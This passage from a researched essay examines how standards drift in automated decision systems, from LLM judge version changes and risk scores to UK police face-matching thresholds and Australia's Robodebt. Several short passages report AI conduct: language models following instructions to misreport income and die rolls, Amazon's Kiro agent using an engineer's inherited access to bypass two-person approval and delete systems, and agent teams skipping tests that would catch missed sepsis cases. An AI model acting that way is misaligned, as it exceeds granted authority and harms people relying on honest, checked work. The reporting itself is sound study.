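Upgrades don't always have such large effects, and they don't always make a model stricter. Of the eleven steps between successive generations that Guo compared, six lowered the accept share by 25 points or more, and five moved it by 12 points or less. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested five version changes on 977 Brazilian student essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, and all five shifted the average mark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get much worse, even if they wrote as well as the year before.

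In four of the five changes, the models' agreement with human markers clearly shifted along with the marks. This refuted Sunkavalli's expectation of "silent drift", in which the marks would shift while agreement stayed the same. An organization that kept comparing its model with human decisions would therefore often have had some warning.

If each version has its own scale, it helps to some extent to ignore the scores and take a fixed share from the top, as Kentucky did. The two Opus versions ranked papers fairly similarly, and when Guo had each pick its top 30% from a set of 56, they agreed on about 12 of 17. Nearly a third of the selected papers still depended on which version was used.

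Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a much worse case. They had open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged, score research proposals. After a minor update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. With so many ties, a top-30% rule hardly selects on quality. The model still wrote specific criticisms of each proposal, so someone who read a few reviews would have had no reason to worry. The same update caused no such collapse when the models reviewed computer code, so testing it on code would not have revealed the problem with proposals.

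### What an engineer would find afterwards

Suppose an engineer compares the agency's system, settings included, with a copy made a year earlier. If only the base rate has changed, the two will be identical, and the evidence of the change will be in the results of the investigations, if the agency keeps them. If the workload has doubled, the software will also be identical, because the limit is still 8,000 reviews. But the lowest score that received a review will have risen, which anyone can work out if the agency has stored the scores.

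Retraining does leave a technical trace, a new model file, though the file may be on the supplier's computers. A feedback loop leaves the same trace as any other retraining. Comparing the new file with the old one would show that the model had changed, but not that its own flags had caused the change. Proving that would require evidence about people whom nobody investigated.

When an agency rents a language model, the supplier can replace the model without any change to the agency's own files. The agency can request a named version and record the name, but the name is not always enough to identify the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day for a month in its chat interface, and also asked how recent its knowledge was. The model answered January 2026 on 23 days and the end of August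 on six. On those six days, its comments were longer and its average score for the reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. A model's account of itself is unreliable, but the scores changed along with the answer, so the supplier had probably put a different model or configuration behind the same name, which users could have discovered only by asking the model.

That was a chat product, but businesses can ask for a fixed version of a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, states that it does not alter the weights or configuration of an existing version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) nevertheless found that a supposedly fixed version began to refuse two questions about veterinary matters between June and August. Two questions are thin evidence, and the cause may have been a safety filter outside the model, though the person asking is refused either way.

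Outsiders can catch some of these changes by repeating the same test. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and counted the refusals. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues note that the Israel change came amid concern over the war in Gaza, and the abortion change came as Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills sent by mail. But refusal counts can't show whether someone at OpenAI chose the changes or they were side effects of an update.

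## How do the people around the system shift the standard?

People can change the operating rule through how they read the software's output and what they ask it to do, even if the software stays the same. In the hypothetical benefits office, claimants can face a different standard if the reviewing officer becomes warier or the director gives the supplier a vague goal.

### What a score does to a reviewer

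The best-known worry about reviewers is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A pilot may overlook a fault because no warning light came on, or a doctor may order a needless test because the software recommended it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a program make mistakes start to ignore its good advice too.

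A risk score can also change how much a person cares about risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) divide a decision into two steps, estimating a risk and weighing it against other concerns. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial estimates the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, then weighs that chance against the defendant's liberty. Officials who adopt risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the judge weighs it.

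To test this, Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people online in the United States. About half acted as judges in pretrial hearings, and the rest ruled on applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, half saw a computer's risk score and half did not. Most participants made yes-or-no decisions, but a quarter only estimated the risk. Green and Chen used the average of these estimates as the measure of perceived risk, because asking the deciders for their own would have made them think about risk. They could then compare decisions made with and without a score at the same level of perceived risk.

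In the loan task, the score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. Rejections should have fallen to about 15%, according to Green and Chen's simulations. They stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, because participants who saw a score became more cautious. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it.

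The pretrial score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk. They became less likely to jail defendants who seemed low-risk and more likely to jail those who seemed high-risk. Overall detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, and the decisions became slightly more accurate. But in the simulations, the change in how participants weighed risk widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates by 1.9 percentage points.

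Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. If judges reacted the same way, they would give risk more weight without anyone having decided that they should.

Green and Chen acknowledge that laypeople in an online task are not judges or loan officers. The payments may also have skewed the comparison, because Green and Chen paid estimators for accuracy but did not pay deciders for it, which gave the estimators more reason to adopt the score. If the deciders partly ignored the score, they still thought the applicants were risky, and some of their apparent caution came from the study's design. This matters most for the loan result, where the estimates fell furthest.

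### Reviewers who correct the score

Evidence from real child welfare workers is more encouraging. When Allegheny County introduced its screening tool, a fault made the software read some facts about families as zero, so hotline staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions.

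The tool influenced which reports the staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of the reports left to their judgment both before and after it arrived, probably because the county investigated as many as its resources allowed. But among reports that should have scored high enough for an investigation by default, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also caught many of the errors. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often right, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

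They were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly marked a report for investigation by default, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports marked for investigation by default. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but overruling the default required a supervisor's approval.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that the county's staff also made decisions with a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. In a summary of the research, the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked parents' criminal records only for signs of drug abuse, because a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". The finding of a smaller gap is compatible with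 the result of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared staff with and without the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff could correct the scores because they heard the calls, could open the county's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. That experience is lost as people leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool. Senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even for cases with similar scores and characteristics. Staff turnover could therefore change which families the county investigates, even if the model and threshold stay the same.

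Reviewers may also give some parts of the scale more weight than others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If so, a model update that moves families from 9 to 12 on a 20-point scale may matter far less than one that moves them from 15 to 19.

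None of this refutes Green and Chen, because a worker can recognize a wrong score and still give risk more weight than before. Decisions in Allegheny moved closer to the scores after the county began using the tool, but this could be because staff had better information, because they cared more about the kind of risk the tool predicts, or both. The county's records don't include what each worker believed about each family, so they can't show which explanation is right.

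### How to measure a score's effect

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organization changes its policy whenever it introduces a score, because the score changes what reviewers do. Telling a nurse that a patient has an 80% risk of sepsis helps the patient only if the nurse does something differently. The organization also decides who sees the score, what they may do about it and whether they must explain disagreeing with it. Testing the score's accuracy on old records doesn't evaluate any of these choices.

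In their notation, Z is 1 if the decision-maker has the score and 0 if not, and D is the decision, for example 1 for detaining someone and 0 for releasing them. The score's average effect on decisions is then

average of D(Z = 1) − D(Z = 0).

Each real case has only one of the two values, since a judge either saw the score or did not. Comparing people with high scores to people with low scores does not help, because they differ in other ways too. Researchers can compare decisions from before and after judges began seeing the score, though other things may also have changed. A better method is to show judges the score in a randomly chosen subset of cases.

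*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomized trial of this kind with a pretrial risk score. The judge went against slightly more than 30% of the score's recommendations, so the judge wasn't following it blindly. In the other 70% of cases, the judge might have made the same decision anyway, and only a comparison with hearings where the judge had no score can show how much it mattered.

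The benefits office could run a similar test by hiding the score from its officers in a random tenth of the flagged files. If officers restored payments more often in those files, the score was making them stricter. The office should also check who benefited, because the average can stay steady while the people affected change, as happened in Allegheny.

Agencies often lack the data for this. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes extensive information on how accurate its pretrial tool is but not on how release decisions change with the score.

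### Getting a result without ordering it

People who instruct a system can also shift the standard, especially if they only have to name a goal. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned them four extra cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while the rest used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

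| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for training the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

When other participants could choose whether to delegate, about half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

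Part of the gap between the methods comes from how honesty was counted. The dial had seven settings, and only full accuracy counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Their explanation is that a vague instruction makes cheating morally easier. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to enter something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". A participant using the dial asks for more profit and the program works out which rolls to misreport, so the participant gets the money without writing down the lie.

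The researchers also let people write instructions in ordinary language, either for a person or for a large language model. In the die game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the instructions were for a human or a machine. In a second task, about taxes, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

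The agents' responses differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply. The language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy. When the die game included only a general reminder about fairness, three of the four models still usually followed instructions to cheat. All four, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

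Employees can protect a written rule by objecting to instructions that break it. If the director of the benefits office told officers to suspend payments on weak evidence, some would probably object, and a union or a newspaper might hear about it. If the director can give the same instruction to a program that carries it out, no officer has to go along with it.

A director may not need to give such an order. Suppose the director asks the supplier to cut losses from fraud by 20%, and the supplier's engineers do it by lowering the threshold. This was an unpublished decision if the director expected it and an undecided change if not, but in either case the only document may be a memo about savings.

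Most participants in the die game probably knew what their choice of training data would lead to. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what each set of training data would lead to, the most common answers were correct. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people make decisions they can later deny than that standards change without anyone knowing.

The game also differs from an agency in ways that make its percentages hard to transfer. Unlike a die roll, "good reason to think" has no single correct reading. The participants kept the money, while a benefits director usually has a budget target and colleagues who may ask questions. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks left out collusion and other social complications. Still, people in an agency probably also find it easier to ask for a questionable result when they don't have to spell out how to get it.

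### When the instructions go to agents

AI agents choose and carry out many steps toward a goal, so human decisions are further apart. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They coded 56 as "accumulated behavioral drift", in which an agent gradually departs from its role or its user's wishes, and 44 as "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission given for one purpose extends to others.

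The databases collect failures that became public, many of them involving chatbots and voice assistants, and one incident can fall into several categories. So these numbers do not measure how often agents change an organization's rules. In 43 of the 56 drift cases, people were involved at each step. In one such case, ChatGPT addressed users by first names they had never given it.

A few of the incidents resemble a rule change. Over three weeks, customers talked a Claude agent running an office vending business into repeated discounts, until it was charging nothing for some goods and the business went broke. Nobody had told the agent to stop seeking a profit. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the two-person approval that such changes normally require. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a cloud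 service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The two-person rule was still in force, but whoever gave Kiro the engineer's access had in practice exempted Kiro from it.

Dividing work among several agents can shift a standard too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose how many missed cases to accept to save money, which is the same choice people make when they set a threshold.

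A single agent and a team of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers) made this choice differently. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the programs caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had one part to write, and teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, notice that it missed sick people, or fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviors. This is a statistical association, based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. Teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points,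 on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There, the same behaviors consistently helped explain the gap for only one model.

Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable fix was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. An agency that splits a case between several agents might want to do the same. Otherwise, each agent can do its own part correctly while none of them checks who ends up losing benefits.

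### Does human review make a tool low-risk?

Organizations often defend an automated system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, such as a benefits officer, a detective checking a face match or an officer approving a target. In the United States, this argument can determine which safeguards apply. A federal policy of April 2025 calls a system "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them for harm and offer appeals, although their chief AI officers can waive these requirements.

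The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, listed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact, according to the news site FedScoop. It determined that another 46 were not high-impact, although the policy presumes that they are. One of those 46 was ELITE, an app that immigration agents use to map potential deportation targets.

*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls the department's reasoning a fallacy. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, and that the system has already filtered what they see. One example is a network of surveillance towers that detect people near the border and alert agents. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

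The department answers in its published list of AI uses that its staff do not fully rely on the outputs when they make decisions, and that the tower software "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". This argument has some merit. An agent who follows an alert can see whether a person or a cow set it off, and still has to decide what to do. If every tool that directed an official's attention counted as a principal basis for what followed, the category would include a lot of ordinary equipment.

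But the policy's wording does not require full reliance. An earlier policy also used the phrase "a principal basis," and Just Security, an online law and policy journal, pointed out then that such a basis need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one.

Froude's claim that nobody can review an output independently is too strong, given how often the hotline staff in Allegheny corrected bad scores. But those staff heard every call, including the ones with low scores. A border agent who responds to alerts can discover false positives, but has no list of the people the tower missed. Similarly, if benefits officers open only the files that the program flags, they won't see the cases it missed.

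Whether human review works therefore depends on what reviewers can see and how often they overrule the system. An agency can measure both. When DHS classifies a tool as not high-impact because a human reviews its output, it exempts the tool from the testing and monitoring that could show whether the review works.

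## Who sets the match threshold in police facial recognition?

British police also defend a system by pointing to the people who review its output. Their Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people they have arrested. Detectives with a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, can search these images for similar faces. The software scores how similar each stored face is to the suspect's and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks through the results, and an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms.

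In autumn 2024, police chiefs raised the threshold because the software was returning the wrong people far more often for some groups than for others. A month later they reversed the change. The public learned of both changes only in December 2025, and the police and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, still refused to say what the threshold was.

### An upgrade tested a year later

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) dates the face search to 2013. The biometrics commissioner, whose job then covered only DNA and fingerprints, had asked police to keep him informed. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, he heard about the face search five days after it went live.

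The Home Office upgraded the search algorithm in 2021 and tested it in 2022. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the tests found seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

Someone clearly decided to install better software, but it is less clear that anyone decided how alike two faces must be before police treat a person as a possible suspect. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, notes in *Facial Recognition Technologies* that thresholds for different face-matching algorithms are not directly comparable. Either someone chose a new threshold, or the Home Office accepted the one that came with the software.

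If the people who approved the upgrade did not know how its errors would be distributed across groups, then to that extent they did not decide on the change. The upgrade may not have made the inequality worse, since earlier versions had similar biases and performed worse overall. From 2022 the Home Office had the test results and kept the system running, so ignorance does not explain why the standard stayed in place.

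In 2025, police were still using an old version of the software. Its maker, Cognitec, released that version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the system in the winter of 2023. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some photographs were posed like custody images, and others were selfies or snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody images, which showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

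In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any face the software returned was a false positive, and without a threshold it would always return one.

The table shows how often the first kind of search found the right person and how often the second kind returned a wrong one.

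| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

News reports highlighted the finding that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. This is true at a threshold of 0.8, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. At 0.7 they were 71.6% and 14.9%, so the ratio was less than five, though far more Black women's photographs produced a wrong match. A figure for the bias therefore means little without the threshold. The average for Black people also combines very different rates for women and men. At 0.8, the rate for Black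 men was only 0.4%, well below the 5.3% for Asian men.

A high threshold makes the software miss more people, and these errors also vary by race. At 0.9 it returned no wrong faces, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers in the database, compared with 91% of the white volunteers and 98% of the Asian volunteers. In real use, some of the people it missed would be offenders the police want to find.

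False positives put people at risk if their old custody images resemble the suspect, and these people are usually of the same race and sex as the suspect. The laboratory estimated who they would be, assuming that the people police search for have the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. White men made up about 69% of the arrests used in the estimate, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 29% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests and would be 9% of the people wrongly placed there.

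Real searches could be less accurate than the laboratory's, because its photographs were mostly clear and the real database is about a hundred times larger. A larger database gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. The real database doesn't contain equal numbers of each group, so the exact proportions would differ.

### A threshold raised and lowered

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*. Police chiefs learned of them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's police forces, then ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

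According to the council's documents, as quoted by Wilding and Boffey, the change had greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its order the month after giving it.

The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because three quarters of the searches that used to return a possible match now returned none. Police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, about 21,000 a month, so at that rate the higher threshold would have left nearly 9,000 more searches a month without a possible lead. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. But pictures from security cameras are often blurred or taken from a bad angle, and even a correct match may then score low. The lost leads may have included many correct ones, or they may have been mostly false.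 The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show which, because both figures include every search with a possible match, right or wrong. To find out, someone would have to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many were the right person.

Both moves look like decisions under the definition in the first section. The council knew the rule was changing and roughly how this would affect different groups, and it recorded its reasons. Its authority to set the threshold is harder to confirm. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that no act of Parliament deals specifically with facial recognition or how police should use it. Still, nobody seems to have had a better claim to set the threshold than the police chiefs.

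So the reversal was an unpublished decision. However the old threshold was first set, police chiefs had now compared it with a fairer alternative and chosen to restore it.

Very few people outside policing could have objected. Jones says that Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, but does not mention the threshold. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it that December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, met regularly with the Home Office and police bodies throughout this time, but did not learn of the bias until about a week before publication. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

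Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that earlier in 2025 the police inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a suitable image. More searches at the same threshold produce more wrong matches, and the public debated that recommendation without the laboratory's figures.

The Home Office says that at the threshold police currently use, the software returns a match in over 99% of searches when the right person is in the database. The laboratory's results suggest that this threshold is about 0.8 or lower. But the false positive rate for Black women rises from 10% at 0.8 to 72% at 0.7, so the Home Office's figure doesn't establish whether such errors are occasional or routine.

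### Live cameras and published settings

Police are more open about live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people. POST gives 0.6 as the threshold for some police systems. At that setting, the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 (about one in 200) were wrong, and made 962 arrests. The false positive rate among everyone scanned was 0.0003%, or roughly one person in 330,000.

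The live system and the database use different algorithms, so 0.6 is not necessarily a laxer standard than 0.8. A reader also needs test results for the same algorithm to interpret a published threshold. Such results exist for the live system. A summary of an earlier laboratory study, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reports settings at which the differences between groups were not statistically significant. An outsider who has the threshold and the full test results can check whether a force is using one of those settings.

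A government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, gives the match threshold for each of 18 sessions at the port of Holyhead in Wales, some of them in February 2026. It also lists the size of the watchlist, the number of faces scanned and the number of alerts. The threshold was always 0.64, but the watchlist grew from 1,942 people in early November to 6,535 in February. Comparing each traveler with more than three times as many people makes a chance resemblance more likely, even at the same threshold.

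The cameras at Holyhead scanned about 10,000 faces, and the table lists no false alerts. This is little evidence of accuracy, because at the Metropolitan Police's error rate, nobody would expect a false alert among so few faces. On February 25, two sessions each recorded an arrest but no alerts. This may be a clerical error, or officers may have recognized the people themselves. Anyone who reads the table can ask about this discrepancy, but people outside the police can't raise similar questions about a database search whose settings they don't know.

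The published Holyhead table cannot show how many wanted people walked past without an alert, or the race of the people stopped. Publishing a number also does not guarantee that the system is fair. Essex Police suspended its live cameras because of potential racial bias, then revised its policies and said it was confident it could start using them again, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

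### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The Home Office's main response to the laboratory's findings is that the software does not make decisions. Police must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at it, and they must find other support before they act. These checks were in place before the laboratory's tests. According to the police chiefs' documents, as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

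This is a reasonable defense of a low threshold. If reviewers reliably reject wrong faces, a long list of candidates takes police some time to check but helps them find more offenders. A high threshold removes correct matches before anyone can look at them.

But the laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show how many errors reviewers catch. The reviewers' task is also hard, because the software has picked out the closest lookalikes from millions of faces. Even good reviewers might reduce the number of wrong matches without changing the ratio between groups. Suppose police search for 10,000 Black women and 10,000 white women, none of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory's rates imply about 990 searches with a wrong match in the first group and 10 in the second. If reviewers reject 95% of the wrong matches in both groups, about 50 remain in the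 first and at most one in the second.

The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weaker evidence than it seems. Police can question people or search their homes without arresting them, and Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the elected commissioners who oversee local police forces said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

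A wrongful arrest came to light soon afterwards. In January 2026, police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition error. According to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, he offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody anyway. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They have now taken a second photograph, and he worries that it will lead to more mistaken matches.

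The government had asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, inspectors found that some officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without checking them sufficiently. This is the automation bias that the review was supposed to prevent. Inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, a person who came under suspicion because of a wrong match may never learn why, and inspectors cannot count the case.

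By the same account, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold went up in 2024. The two figures may count different searches, or police may have been submitting better pictures. A lower threshold would also produce such a rise, and outsiders cannot rule that out while the setting is secret.

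The data regulator has also audited how five forces run these systems. It made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part, as Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported in August 2026. The recommendations covered senior oversight of staff and checks on accuracy and bias, among other things.

### The planned law

On November 4, 2026, the government announced a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police technologies would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. The government would also write a legal code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

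The announcement does not specify who will set thresholds or whether police must publish them. In the introduction to the government's formal response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises "specific powers and obligations" for those who use the technology but does not mention thresholds. The code of practice could still cover them. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists several open questions, including who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge.

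The closest thing to an official answer is in a second *Summary* (2025), on tests of a replacement algorithm that the Home Office has bought from another company, Idemia. Forces can start using it in 2027. The Home Office says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, and that "policing" can then consider any necessary changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". This leaves decisions about the threshold with the people who raised and lowered it in 2024.

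The promised bias tests might not prevent a repeat. In November 2026 the Home Office described the new algorithm as "without bias", but in its earlier summary it had said only that the algorithm shows no significant differences between groups at some settings. The old algorithm also met that description at a threshold of 0.9, where it returned no wrong faces for any group. If the law requires a test but does not specify the range of thresholds to test, a force could use a tested algorithm at a threshold where it returns the wrong people far more often for some groups.

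## How did welfare rules change inside the software that applied them?

Unlike the British police system, two Australian welfare systems had no score and no threshold that somebody could raise or lower, but they still applied a different standard from the one in the law. Colorado's programmers had miscoded hundreds of rules, but each Australian system went wrong at a single step. One divided a year's income by 26, and the other kept applying a rule that Parliament had replaced. In the Netherlands, a machine-learning model helped choose whom to investigate, though much of the harm came from how officials and judges interpreted the law.

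### Robodebt: a year's income in equal slices

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their own earnings, and some report too little. The government could check their reports against tax office records, but the available figure was each person's income for the whole year.

In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using the yearly figure anyway, in a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme worked. The software spread a person's annual employment income evenly over the fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the system inferred that they had under-reported and invited them to provide evidence that their report was right. If they did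 not show this, the department demanded repayment.

For example, this creates a debt for a student who works full time from July to December, earning $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and claims no support during that time. From January to June, the student earns nothing, claims support for 13 fortnights and correctly reports zero income. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the tax record shows $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. To keep the numbers simple, this example assumes that the full payment is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150.

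| | Using actual earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on support | $0 | $1,000 |
| Payment due | $600 | $175 |
| Payment received | $600 | $600 |
| "Overpayment" per fortnight | $0 | $425 |
| "Debt" after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

Suppose a second student earns $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims support for the same 13 fortnights and falsely reports no income. This student does owe $5,525. Both students earn $26,000 a year, so no calculation based on annual income alone can distinguish the honest student from the dishonest one.

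Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analyzed the scheme for a later public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. He told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about the error in 2017 but thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

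A mismatch with the tax record justified asking someone about it, but Robodebt treated a missing or inadequate answer as proof of a debt. Because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five years earlier. Under the written rule, people owed money if they had received more than their actual fortnightly earnings allowed. In practice, the scheme treated them as owing money if their averaged income was too high and they could not prove otherwise, which moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

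None of this required machine learning. Anyone could have done the division by hand, but the software could do it for hundreds of thousands of people and send out the letters.

### What officials knew about averaging

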